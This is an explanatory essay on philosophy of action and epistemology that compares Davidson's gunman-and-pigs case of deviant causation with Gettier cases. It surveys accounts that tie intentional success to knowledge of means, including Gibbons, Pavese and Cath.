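# Succeeding by a fluke: the gunman-and-pigs case, Gettier cases, and accounts of intentional success by knowledge or competence

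## What happens in the gunman-and-pigs case, and what is a Gettier case?

The gunman-and-pigs case is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action about what it takes to do something intentionally. A gunman shoots at a man he wants dead. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman achieved the result he intended by acting on his intention, yet he does not seem to have killed the man intentionally. Gettier cases pose a similar puzzle in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. In a Gettier case, named after the American philosopher Edmund Gettier, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, and so does not know what they believe.

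### Davidson's gunman

The usual source for the case is "Freedom to Act", a 1973 essay by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). Davidson credits the example to Daniel Bennett and uses it against a proposal by the philosopher David Armstrong, who wanted to know what we must add to "he tried to do it" to get "he did it intentionally". It is not enough that the trying caused the result, because an attempt can produce the desired effect in a way the agent never expected. Bennett's gunman, who misses "by a mile", illustrates this. Davidson concludes that the causal chain "must follow the right sort of route."

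Armstrong suggested that on the right route, events follow, at least roughly, the reasoning that led the agent to act. The gunman presumably reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the gun would send a bullet into the victim's body, and that the wound would kill him. Events followed this reasoning until the bullet missed, and then the pigs killed the victim.

The word "roughly" is important here. Robinson (2015), in *The Model Penal Code's Conceptual Error on the Nature of Proximate Cause*, describes a shooter with some medical background who aims to stop his victim's heart. The bullet punctures a lung instead, and the victim drowns in his own blood. Robinson, a criminal lawyer, thinks nobody would hesitate to call this murder, and it would be just as odd to deny that the shooter killed intentionally. So a departure from the plan is not enough by itself to show that the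 gunman in the pigs case didn't kill intentionally. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, makes the more general point that every course of events differs a little from what the agent expected, and that plans leave out most of the details.

Davidson was unsure whether anyone could overcome the difficulty about the pigs. He was also more tentative about the gunman than most later writers. He asks whether we want to say that the man killed his victim intentionally, and answers only that the way the killing happened puts this in doubt. Keil, by contrast, thinks none of us would accept it as intentional.

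### The causal theory of action

The example mattered to Davidson because he was the leading modern defender of the causal theory of action. On this theory, behaviour is intentional action when the agent's intention, or his beliefs and desires, cause it in the right way. Davidson illustrates this with a man who saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that sawing it will help. The desire and the belief show what could be said for sawing from the man's point of view, and they also explain why he did it.

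The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets out the main argument for saying that the belief and desire *caused* the sawing, using the example of a man called Larry who goes to the barber for a haircut. Larry also wants cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either pair of belief and desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut. Davidson held that the only way to explain the difference is that one pair caused him to go and the other did not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have to explain the difference in some other way, which is known as "Davidson's Challenge". Later versions of the theory usually put an intention between the belief and desire and the movement, and Davidson himself came to accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

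Without the words "in the right way", the theory is that an event is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states of the agent cause it. Counterexamples are simple to construct by keeping the mental states and the event but connecting them by some freakish causal path. In the pigs case, the man intends to kill, the intention leads him to fire, and the firing causes the death he intended. This meets the bare theory's conditions, so the theory wrongly implies that the killing is intentional.

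Putting the words back gives the right verdict, but it explains very little until someone says which ways are the right ones. Physics doesn't help because, as Keil observes, a stampede breaks no law of nature, and no science sorts causal chains into normal and wayward ones. Philosophers have tried many ways of drawing the distinction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they have not agreed on any.

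Davidson gave up on defining the right way for beliefs and desires to cause an intentional action, but he still held that they are among its causes. He argued that a full definition would amount to a law that whenever such-and-such conditions hold, an agent performs an action with such-and-such an intention. He did not expect anyone to find one, because he did not believe that strict laws connect the mental with the physical. This position is coherent, and Keil defends it under the name "defeatism", but it does not explain what makes the causal chain in the gunman's case go wrong.

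### Basic actions and two kinds of deviance

Philosophers use the idea of a basic action to say where the chain went wrong. A basic action is something an agent does without doing anything else in order to do it, such as moving a finger. The term goes back to Arthur Danto, who wrote of "basic acts"; Davidson calls them primitive actions. Killing someone is normally not basic, since the killer does it by doing something else.

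Davidson's example is a queen who moves her hand so as to pour poison into the king's ear. He argues that she performs a single action, rather than a hand movement that causes a second action, the killing. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and the rest depends on the poison. We can describe her action by mentioning more or fewer of its effects. Whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described. For example, Hamlet's stabbing is intentional when described as killing the man behind the arras but not when described as killing Polonius, although the man is Polonius.

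In the gunman's case, this means that moving his finger, firing the gun and startling the pigs are the same action. That action is intentional when described as firing the gun but not when described as startling the pigs, since he had no thought of them. Whether it is intentional when described as "killing the man" is disputed. This description is harder to classify because, unlike startling the pigs, killing the man is something he was trying to do.

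This is a case of consequential deviance, in which the agent performs a basic action as intended and it leads to the intended outcome, but by a route that makes the outcome seem accidental. In antecedential deviance, the causal chain goes wrong earlier, between the agent's mind and his movement. Davidson's example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. He did not choose to let go, and he did not let go intentionally, even though he was caused to let go by a desire and a belief that would have given him a reason to do so.

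Keil notes that we can retell the story with an intention in place of the want and the belief. The climber decides to let go at once, but his horror at having decided this makes him lose his grip before he can act on the decision. So the problem does not come from Davidson's early use of desires instead of intentions. Davidson thought the climber's case worse than the gunman's and called the difficulty insurmountable.

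*Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry 2009) gives two examples with the same agent and goal. Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and intends to wave a hand in its face. In the first example, she remembers how violently the cat lashes out, her hand starts to shake with nerves, and the cat jumps down when it sees the shaking hand. In the second, she waves as planned, but before the cat notices, the wave brings down a badly installed ceiling fan, and the crash frightens the cat off the sill. Robyn doesn't move the cat intentionally in either example, though she does wave intentionally in the second.

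The same difference separates the climber from the gunman. The gunman intentionally shot at his victim. Keil points out that the climber's loosening of his grip is not intentional under any description, so by Davidson's standard it is not an action. The climber is therefore a counterexample to a theory that is meant to say only what it is to act intentionally, but the gunman is not, because he plainly acted. Both cases are counterexamples to a theory of what it is to do some particular thing intentionally, such as killing a man.

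The two kinds differ in whether the strange part comes before or after the basic action, not in whether it happens inside the agent's body. Keil borrows an example from the philosopher Ralf Stoecker in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a drug that has no effect. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and this cures him. The whole strange sequence happens inside his body, but the case is of the same kind as the gunman and the pigs, since he did give himself the injection and the strange part came afterward.

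### Gettier's ten coins

Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), published ten years before Davidson's essay, refuted the justified-true-belief analysis of knowledge. On this analysis, a person knows something exactly when it is true, he believes it, and he has justification for believing it. The analysis requires truth because nobody can know what is false, and belief because we do not ordinarily know what we do not believe. It requires justification to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. Gettier found similar definitions in A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm. Textbooks often present the justified-true-belief analysis as the view philosophers had always held, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) calls "a bit of a convenient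 fiction".

Gettier assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that if someone is justified in believing one claim, correctly deduces a second from it, and accepts the second on that basis, they are justified in believing the second too.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted the coins in Jones's pocket and found ten. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the successful applicant has ten coins in his pocket. By the second assumption, he is justified in believing this too.

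Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, without knowing it. So his conclusion is true, and he believes it with justification, but he does not know it. He based it on the coins in the pocket of a man who will not get the job, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has not counted.

A second example in the paper works the same way. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

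The argument shows that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. Each may still be necessary, and most epistemologists think it is. This kind of example was not new. The encyclopedia quotes one from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, in which thirsty travellers head for what looks like water. It is a mirage, but when they reach the spot there happens to be water under a rock. As in the gunman case, all the listed conditions are met but the way they are connected seems to be at fault, so it is natural to compare the two problems.

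### Cause, intention and blame

Three questions about the gunman are easy to confuse: whether he caused the death, whether he killed the man intentionally, and whether he is to blame.

The gunman did cause the death, in the ordinary sense. If he had not fired, the pigs would not have stampeded and the man would have lived. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test, and Bernstein points out in *Deviant Causation and the Law*, which uses water buffalo instead of pigs, that such cases pass it. For Davidson, causing someone's death in this way is killing him. On that view the gunman killed his victim, and the only question is whether he did so intentionally.

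Lawyers usually require more than but-for causation before they hold a person accountable for a result. In a standard example discussed by Robinson, a shooter misses, the victim runs away, and twenty blocks later a piano being lifted to an upper window falls and kills him. Everyone agrees, Robinson writes, that this is only attempted murder. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, describes such results as "too remote or accidental". It is less certain how a court would treat the pigs, because they are much closer to the shot than the piano is. Bernstein thinks the law leaves open whether a killer by stampede is as culpable as one whose bullet hits. When a lawyer says that the shooting was not the "legal cause" of the piano death, this is partly a claim about what it would be fair to hold the shooter liable for, which is a separate question from what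 the shooting brought about.

The gunman is to blame for trying to kill someone, and would be even if the pigs had never stirred. People disagree about whether he deserves more blame because the man died. Robinson reports general agreement that attempted murder is a lesser crime than murder, but also that some scholars think the resulting harm should make no difference. Someone on either side can still deny that the killing was intentional.

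Blame may also distort judgments about intention. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015), in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*, found that when a goal comes about by a deviant route, people see more intention in immoral actions than in morally neutral ones. So it helps to have an example like Barry's, in which nobody does anything wrong. Andy, a terrible basketball player who thinks he is good at free throws, flings the ball wildly towards the hoop. It veers far to the right. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that turns on a fan, which blows the ball in. Andy meant the ball to go in, and it went in because he threw it. He did nothing blameworthy, but it would be just as strange to give him credit for the shot as to say that he made it intentionally.

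## How closely does the gunman match a Gettier case?

To see whether the gunman's killing and Smith's belief about the ten coins go wrong in the same way, we have to match the parts of one case to the parts of the other.

### Matching the parts

Smith's belief corresponds to the gunman's attempt. A belief can be true or false and an attempt can succeed or fail, so truth corresponds to success. Justification has no single obvious counterpart, but it roughly corresponds to whatever makes an attempt good, such as a sensible plan or skill in carrying it out. Knowledge then corresponds to achieving something intentionally.

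In the comparison with Gettier cases, belief corresponds better to an attempt than to an intention, because someone can intend for years to kill a man without doing anything about it. In *Refitting the Mirrors*, Miracchi and Carter (2022) likewise pair belief with the intention someone has while acting, not with an earlier decision.

Morton's *Accomplishing Accomplishment* gives two everyday cases. A woman sees a cyclist a hundred metres away in fading light and feels sure it is her friend Frank, though she couldn't say why. If her eyes have adjusted and she remembers Frank's face and posture well, she knows it is him. If a stray chain of thought made her expect Frank and the cyclist just happened to be him, she has a true belief but no knowledge. In the same light, a golfer sinks a ten-foot putt, slightly uphill, on a badly cut lawn. Experienced golfers can do this through skill, but sometimes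 the ball goes in by luck. In both cases, the person may be unable to tell whether it was skill or luck.

The parallel also holds for luck that undermines neither knowledge nor success. Someone who turns her head at random and sees a rare bird still knows that the bird is there. Morton's practical counterpart is a person who catches a dollar coin before it rolls down a drain. The coin fell just then by chance, but he still succeeded in gaining a dollar. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, suggests that luck matters when it is in the connection between trying and succeeding, not when it is in having tried at all. If the victim had wandered into range by chance and the bullet had hit him, the gunman would have killed him intentionally.

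### Bad luck cancelled by good luck

*The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski 1994) gives a recipe for making Gettier cases. It starts with a belief that is justified strongly enough for knowledge but is false through bad luck, then adds good luck, independent of the justification, that makes the belief true after all. For example, Mary looks into a dim living room and thinks she sees her husband in his usual chair. She has often recognised him in this light, but this time the man is his brother, who she thinks is in Australia. Her husband happens to be on the other side of the room, where she can't see him. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is therefore true, but it isn't knowledge.

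In the gunman's case, the miss is the bad luck and the pigs are the good luck. The miss counts as bad luck only if he is normally a decent shot. Davidson's story leaves this open, so we have to assume it to get a close match with a Gettier case. If he is hopeless, his success is more like a lucky guess, as is the one-off basket by Barry's terrible free-throw shooter. Ward (2023) uses archers to draw this distinction in *Extending Credit*. An archer who hits the bullseye with his eyes closed resembles someone who guesses correctly, whereas one whose arrow is blown off course by one gust and back by another resembles someone in a Gettier case.

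Zagzebski requires the good luck to be independent only of what justifies the belief, so the pigs can fit her recipe even though they would not have stampeded without the shot. The stampede depended on the gun going off, not on how well the man aimed, and a shot fired with his eyes closed could have startled the pigs just as much. Turri describes the justification in a Gettier case as "oddly disconnected from the truth", and the gunman's marksmanship is disconnected from the death in much the same way.

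Zagzebski uses the recipe to argue that a family of analyses must fail. Suppose that knowledge is true belief plus a further ingredient that makes truth likely without guaranteeing it. Then a false belief can have the ingredient, and luck can make that belief true without making it knowledge. The same reasoning applies to action. Suppose that killing someone intentionally is trying to kill him, with enough skill and planning, and thereby causing his death. Skill and planning don't guarantee success, so a skilled attempt can go wrong, and a herd of pigs can then cause the death.

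Zagzebski sees three ways out, and each has a counterpart for intentional action. The first is to say that no false belief is ever justified, which is like saying that no skilled attempt ever fails, so a good marksman could never miss through bad luck. The second is to allow so much luck in knowledge that Smith does know about the coins, which is like accepting that the gunman killed his victim intentionally. The third is to add a separate condition about luck. In the causal theory, the phrase "in the right way" serves as that condition, so a better list of skills and plans would not remove its vagueness.

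*Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a Gettier case. Even if this is right, Zagzebski's argument needs only one successful case against each analysis, not a recipe that always works. Zagzebski also applies the recipe to a driver who happens to look at a real barn in an area full of fake ones, but philosophers disagree about whether this kind of environmental luck prevents knowledge.

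### Chisholm's nephew

The recipe fits some deviant cases better than others. *True Beliefs and Intentional Actions* (Di Maio 2025) compares Gettier's problem with a case from Roderick Chisholm. As *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* retells it, a nephew who wants to kill his uncle becomes so agitated that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew's desire caused the death he wanted, but he killed his uncle by accident.

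Di Maio argues that both problems show the need for an adequate connection between explanation, justification and outcome. The nephew's case does show this, but he is a poorer match for Smith than the gunman is. He was still on his way to kill his uncle and had not yet made an attempt, so bad luck could not have spoiled a good one. His own nerves cause the problem, as they do for Davidson's climber. A closer match for the nephew would be a juror who hears strong evidence of guilt, faints from shock, hits his head and wakes up convinced that the defendant is guilty. The juror's good evidence caused his belief, but he doesn't hold the belief *on the basis of* that evidence. This is a different fault from Smith's, since Smith reasoned properly from his evidence.

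Di Maio's proposed solution draws on Michael Bratman's planning theory, which treats an intention as a distinct state, like a plan, rather than a combination of belief and desire. This may help with the nephew, depending on what he had settled on doing. It's harder to see how it helps with the gunman. However firm and detailed his plan was, he could still miss, and things went wrong after the plan had already led him to shoot.

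### Replies that come in pairs

If the two problems have the same structure, we would expect philosophers to try similar solutions to both, and they have.

| Reply to Gettier | Reply to deviance |
|---|---|
| The reasoning must contain no false step | Events must not depart from the plan |
| The belief must come from a reliable method | The agent must have reliable control over the result |
| The truth must be due to intellectual virtue | The success must be due to competence |
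| Knowledge comes first: it is not true belief plus something else | Action comes first: it is not an intention plus a movement or result |

The replies in the top row fail in the same two ways. They are too strict, because an error need not prevent knowledge or intentional action. Someone who counts 53 guests when there are 52 can still know that forty chairs are too few, and Robinson's shooter can kill intentionally even though the bullet hits a lung instead of the heart. They are also too lenient. Zagzebski describes a doctor who diagnoses virus X from a patient's symptoms and high antibody levels. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. But the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to show. The diagnosis is true and relies on no false belief, but the doctor doesn't know that it is true. Similarly, Gibbons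 describes a bomber whose plan is so vague that even a freak explosion fits it.

Requiring reliability doesn't rule out lucky success either. A reliable method sometimes goes wrong, and luck can then make the resulting belief true. Similarly, a marksman who hits his target 99 times out of 100 can miss, and the shot can stampede pigs that trample his intended victim to death.

Ward reports that defenders of the virtue reply have concluded from the parallel that Gettier's problem is just one instance of the problem of deviant causal chains, and so a problem for metaphysicians rather than epistemologists. Ward would rather solve it than leave it to metaphysicians, and *An attempt at a general solution* (2024) proposes one account for skilled performance, knowledge, perception and intentional action. Sosa's *On Metaphysical Analysis* (2015) also offers a common account of action, perception and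 knowledge.

The replies in the bottom row reject the kind of analysis that the recipe is used against. *Disjunctivism about Intending* defends an "action first" view modelled on "knowledge first" epistemology, and reports an argument by Richard Holton for treating intentional action as basic. Combining the mental part of one intentional action with the surroundings of another may not produce an intentional action. For example, one archer might aim left to allow for a wind from the left, while another aims right to allow for a wind from the right. Both hit the target intentionally, but with the first archer's aim and the second archer's wind, the arrow would miss.

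This shows that intentional action is more than a suitable state of mind plus suitable surroundings, described independently of each other. It could still have an analysis, because the causal theory already requires a relation between the two, although specifying that relation has always been difficult.

### Williamson's mirror

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the resemblance reflects something about how minds work in general. In *Knowing and Believing, Acting and Intending*, he holds that knowledge is to belief as intentional action is to intention, with the "direction of fit" reversed.

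Philosophers usually explain direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, he should change what he buys, not what he wrote. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct the list. An intention is like the shopper's list because the world is supposed to come to fit it, whereas a belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to fit the world.

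In 2000 Williamson paired belief with desire. He later replaced desire with intention because practical reasoning starts from beliefs and desires and ends in an intention. On his later view, belief aims at knowledge and intention aims at action, and when the whole system works well, people act on what they know. Smith and the gunman both fall short of these aims, even though Smith's belief is true and the gunman's victim is dead.

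Miracchi and Carter agree that knowledge stands to belief as action stands to intention, but deny that reversed directions of fit explain this. If reversed directions of fit did explain it, each achievement on the side of knowledge should have a counterpart on the side of action, and vice versa. Understanding a subject seems to belong with knowledge, but failing to understand is not just having a belief that falls short of knowledge. An amateur chess player may know which pieces threaten which and still not grasp how these facts fit together. Miracchi and Carter also ask what the counterpart of musical improvisation, which belongs with action, would be.

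They also argue that neither side has only one direction of fit. A ballroom dancer who is following has to fit her movements to her partner's, and someone who intends something impossible or wrong should change the intention rather than the world. Anscombe placed the shopper's mistake in his performance only if the mismatch was the only mistake. Someone who wants to know something is also trying to change the world, by bringing herself into the right relation to the facts.

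Their alternative is to treat knowledge and intentional action as two kinds of "achievement", a technical term that doesn't imply difficulty. Each achievement has a corresponding attempt and guarantees that some condition holds, for instance that the belief is true or that the agent has done what she intended. It also requires the right relation between the attempt and the condition. In Gettier cases and deviant cases, the attempt and the condition are both present, but the right relation between them is missing.

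The comparison with the gunman needs only this, so it holds even if Miracchi and Carter are right about direction of fit. But they don't say what the right relation is. They think it can't be broken down into independent, non-mental parts, and they explain attempts in terms of achievements instead of the other way round. Their account identifies where the gunman's case goes wrong, but it doesn't explain why pigs are a worse route to the victim's death than a punctured lung.

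### Where the match is loose

The most important difference is that the gunman's shot caused the death, whereas the coins in Smith's pocket had nothing to do with his belief. Morton's rough tests for knowledge and accomplishment reflect this difference. A person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false, and what a person accomplishes would not have happened if he had not intended it. Smith fails the test for knowledge, because with only nine coins in his own pocket he would have held the same belief and it would have been false. But the gunman passes the test for accomplishment, because without his intention there would have been no shot and no stampede. Morton knows that such tests have exceptions and uses them only as approximations.

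This matters because a solution to Gettier's problem might not carry over. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* includes the causal theory of knowing among the proposed solutions. Requiring a causal link between the fact and the belief excludes Smith, but requiring one between the attempt and the death doesn't exclude the gunman. He more closely matches a case in which the fact causes the belief by a fluke. Suppose the heat of a room jams a thermometer's needle, which happens to stick at the room's actual temperature. Someone who reads the thermometer forms a true belief caused by the temperature, but she doesn't know how warm the room is.

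Another difference is that many beliefs are true or false as soon as someone forms them, while an action takes time and the agent can often correct it along the way. Harry Frankfurt argued that causal theories leave out this ability to intervene, and thought this was why they had trouble with deviance. The ability matters little in Davidson's version, where the gunman can do nothing about the bullet once he has fired. But suppose he sees the pigs start to run and drives them towards his victim. Now the killing looks intentional, even though it began with the same miss. An account based only on the moment of firing would miss this. Smith can also improve his position, by counting his own coins, but that would give him new evidence for a belief that was already true.

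Not all knowledge comes from trying, either. Morton points out that people can learn about a neighbour's love affairs while wishing not to, and that a revolutionary can help to bring down a despot while believing that she is failing. These examples count against reducing knowledge to success in trying to get a true belief, or accomplishment to knowing that one has succeeded. They do not count against comparing Smith with the gunman, since Smith did draw an inference and the gunman did take a shot.

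Finally, the gunman falsely expected the bullet to hit, just as Smith falsely believed that Jones would get the job. Smith's final belief was true, and the gunman could also infer something true from his expectation, that if he fired, the man would die. If he was a good marksman, he was justified in believing this, but it was true because of the pigs. So the gunman's case can contain a Gettier case as well as resemble one.

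## Did the gunman lack knowledge of how to get what he wanted?

The gunman was right that the man would die if he fired, but only by luck, so he did not know it. Some philosophers think a lucky success is not intentional because the person lacks this kind of knowledge. On their view, anyone who does something intentionally has knowledge of means, which is knowing that doing one thing is a way to bring about another.

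### Cindy's lottery tickets

*Knowledge in Action* (Gibbons 2001) distinguishes explaining an attempt from explaining a success. Alice wants to stop her car and believes that pressing the pedal will stop it. Her desire and belief explain why she tries but not why the car stops, because she would have tried in the same way if the brakes had failed or someone had glued her shoe to the floor. To explain the success, we must add that her belief was true. This rules out failed brakes, glue and every other obstacle without listing them, since any of them would have made her belief false.

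Gibbons then argues that true belief is not enough either, using three stories in which Cindy buys a lottery ticket and wins. In one, the lottery is fair and Cindy knows that the odds are a million to one against her. Her win is too lucky to be intentional. In another, the lottery is also fair, but Cindy mistakenly believes that it is rigged in her favour. Her resulting belief that she will win if she buys a ticket is justified and true, but her win is just as lucky as before. In the last, the lottery really is rigged in her favour, Cindy knows it, and she wins intentionally. Gibbons concludes that the mistaken Cindy lacks knowledge.

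The stories do not quite isolate knowledge, because the lottery changes too. It is rigged when Cindy knows that she will win and fair when she is mistaken. A cleaner test would keep the lottery rigged and have Cindy believe that it is rigged because a fortune-teller told her so. It is less obvious that she would then win only by accident.

### Bobby's bomb

We could also explain the mistaken Cindy's case without mentioning knowledge, by saying that she did not win in the way she planned. The same explanation works for a driver in another of Gibbons's examples, who stops his car as he intended, but not in the way he planned. He sees an accident ahead and means to stop by braking and turning hard to the right. He hits the accelerator instead, and the car stops when it crashes into the guardrail.

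Gibbons objects that every plan leaves out some details, and that a freak sequence of events can supply them without departing from the plan. For example, Bobby plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses a button on a remote control. He believes this will set off the bomb but has no idea how. A National Security Agency satellite launched to prevent bombings intercepts his signal and sends the uncle a warning, which happens to use a frequency that sets off the bomb.

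Bobby planned only to press the button and blow up the house, and he did both, so what happened matched his plan. Gibbons still judges that Bobby did not set off the bomb or kill his uncle intentionally, because he did not know that the button would work. His belief that it would was justified by what he had learned about the device, but it was true because of the satellite. Smith's belief about the ten coins was also justified by one thing and made true by another.

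Gibbons suggests that knowing how to do something is roughly having a plan that works, and not by accident. The plan need not guarantee success. A driver, for example, normally controls where her car stops, even though any brakes can fail. The method can also be strange, since Gibbons thinks Bobby would have this knowledge if the satellite route became the standard one.

Cath (2014), in *Revisionary Intellectualism and Gettier*, points out that Gibbons does not say whether the remote control would have worked if the satellite had not interfered. If it would have, it is hard to deny that Bobby knew how to set off the bomb, just as people know how to make a phone call even when the network is down. Cath therefore adds that the device transmits on the wrong frequency and would never have worked, so that Bobby's belief is clearly true only by luck.

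### The Knowledge Hypothesis

In *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023) defend a later form of Gibbons's claim, which they call the Knowledge Hypothesis. It holds that knowledge about how to perform an action partly explains why someone performs it intentionally. They take this knowledge to be knowing of a particular means that it is a means to the end. They leave aside basic actions, which need no means. The rival view is that one kind of luck prevents knowledge and another prevents intentional action, and that neither explains the other even when they occur together.

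They motivate the hypothesis with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Susie believes that she can annoy Joe by smoking. In fact, the way she taps on her cigarette box annoys him, and she does this whenever she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she likes, but she does not do it intentionally, because she does not know what annoys him.

But Susie's belief is false, so this example also fits the weaker view that intentional action requires only a *true* belief about means. Pavese uses it in *Know-How, Action, and Luck* to support that weaker requirement. To show that intentional action requires knowledge, we need cases in which the agent's belief is justified and true but not knowledge, such as Bobby's with the faulty transmitter. Pavese and colleagues report experiments in which people were less willing to call an action intentional in several such cases.

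The hypothesis must also specify what the agent has to know. Pavese proposes that the agent must know that a certain way of acting is *sufficiently likely* to succeed, with the threshold depending on the task. Pavese doesn't require the agent to know that she will succeed, because a baseball player who misses nineteen times out of twenty may still hit the ball intentionally the one time he connects, although he could not have known that he would. However, this weaker requirement is easier for the gunman to meet.

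### Charlie's light bulb

The main counterexample to the knowledge requirement comes from Cath. Charlie wants to change a light bulb but has never seen the end of a bulb or the inside of a fitting, so he looks the job up in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. The book's disgruntled author deliberately filled it with wrong instructions. But a computer error at the printers replaced the light bulb entry in just one copy with random text that happens to give clear, correct instructions. Charlie reads that copy and understands it perfectly.

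By the usual standard, Charlie does not know that the method he read about is a way to change a bulb, because his belief is true by an extraordinary coincidence. But he can now change bulbs as well as anyone. If he tried, he would go through the steps in the right order and adjust to any obstacles. It would be odd to say he was not changing the bulb intentionally. If this is right, intentional action does not require knowledge of the means, at least as epistemologists normally understand knowledge.

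Carter and Shepherd (2023), in *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control*, agree that Charlie is in control of what he does, and they add a case in which the agent does not even believe his method will work. Ichiro, a skilled baseball hitter, faces a pitcher who throws underhand. He has no opinion about whether his usual way of batting will work, but he tries it and makes contact. His success is due to talent, not a fluke. A defender of the probabilistic version could reply that Ichiro surely thought he had some chance, but if *some* chance is enough, the requirement excludes very little.

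### Two answers for intellectualists

Charlie is a particular problem for intellectualists, who hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. On a typical version of this view, Charlie knows how to change a bulb only if he knows, of some method, that it is a way for him to change one. Their opponents treat know-how as more like an ability, and Charlie is plainly able to change a bulb.

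Some intellectualists deny that Charlie knows how. Cath attributes this answer to the philosopher Jason Stanley, who tells a parallel story in which Charlie learns by luck where to find a light bulb. We would naturally say that Charlie knows where to find one. But knowing where something is must be a kind of knowing that it is in a certain place, so Stanley infers that we speak loosely in both cases. When we ask whether someone knows how to ride a bicycle, we usually care only whether their beliefs will get them down the road. Cath replies that the parallel story shows at most that we cannot say both that Charlie knows how and that he doesn't know that the method works. It doesn't show which claim to give up.

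This answer must also account for Charlie's actions, because if he changes the bulb intentionally without knowing how, the Knowledge Hypothesis still faces a counterexample. Pavese therefore doubts that people in Charlie's position act intentionally, and gives two reasons to distrust the intuition that they have know-how. One, from Marley-Payne, is that it sounds contradictory to say that Charlie knows how to fix a light bulb but does not know that he needs to unscrew it. The other is that we hesitate to say that a surgeon knows how to perform a very difficult operation if she learned it from a textbook she picked by luck from hundreds. But we might hesitate to say this of any surgeon who had learned such an operation from a book.

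Pavese also has a more general argument:

1. If an action is intentional, it is under the agent's control.
2. If an action succeeds by too much luck, it is not under the agent's control.
3. If an action is based on a belief about means that is true only by luck, as in a Gettier case, it succeeds by too much luck.
4. So an action based on such a belief is not intentional.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Pavese argues that any attempt can fail through a gust of wind or an unsteady hand, but that an attempt based on a luckily true belief can also fail because the belief could easily have been false. This describes Bobby with the faulty transmitter well, but it fits Charlie less well. Charlie's belief is about how light bulbs work, which could not easily have been different. He could easily have read other instructions and believed something else, but with the belief he has, he will succeed.

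Pavese's test for too much luck also seems too strict. It counts a success as too lucky if the agent would have failed in many similar situations. The baseball player who misses nineteen times out of twenty would therefore be too lucky whenever he hits the ball, yet Pavese allows that he can hit it intentionally.

Cath argues instead that Charlie does know that the method is a way to change a bulb, because knowledge of how to act tolerates some kinds of luck. On this proposal, someone knows how to do a thing in certain circumstances if and only if there is a way of doing it that they believe to be one, and this belief can reliably guide them in doing it successfully and intentionally in those circumstances. Cath calls this state "practical knowledge-that". It is knowledge of a method, unlike Elizabeth Anscombe's "practical knowledge", which is an agent's knowledge of what she is doing.

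Cath's proposal depends on when the luck occurs. Charlie was lucky to acquire his belief, which Cath calls upstream luck, but his plan for changing the bulb works reliably and needs no further luck. Bobby, with his faulty transmitter, also needs luck after he has formed his belief and decided to act on it. Cath calls this downstream luck, and thinks only this kind is incompatible with knowing how.

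Pavese accepts this criticism of Gibbons's original cases but thinks that a revised version of Cindy's story avoids it. Cindy justifiably believes that the clerk is handing her a ticket that a conspirator has marked as the winner. There is no conspiracy, but the ticket happens to be the winning one. Pavese argues that all the luck is now upstream, because buying a ticket that one correctly believes to be the winner is a perfectly reliable way to win. Yet Cindy still does not win intentionally.

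Cindy's luck all comes before she has the ticket only if the winner is already settled by then. If the draw takes place after she buys the ticket, she still needs luck at that point, and calling it "the winning ticket" in advance only hides this. The revised story works better with a scratch card, which is already a winner or a loser when the clerk hands it over. Even then, Cindy differs from Charlie, because his method will work on the next bulb, while taking whatever card the clerk offers will probably not win her anything next time.

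Cath's proposal therefore gives plausible results for both Charlie and Bobby. But on this proposal, know-how is a state that can guide someone in acting *intentionally*, so the proposal cannot also explain what acting intentionally is. Cath can take intentional action for granted in giving an account of know-how, but anyone trying to explain what went wrong with the gunman cannot.

### The marksman and the pigs

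Suppose the gunman is an excellent marksman with a good rifle, but a sudden gust carries his bullet wide. He knows how to kill someone by shooting, and he knows that shooting at this man from this distance is very likely to kill him. The gust does not take this knowledge away. Pavese similarly says that when an archer misses because of an unexpected wind, the archer's belief about how to hit the target in normal conditions is still true. If the gunman's shot then startles some pigs and they trample the man to death, the killing results from acting on knowledge of means but is not intentional.

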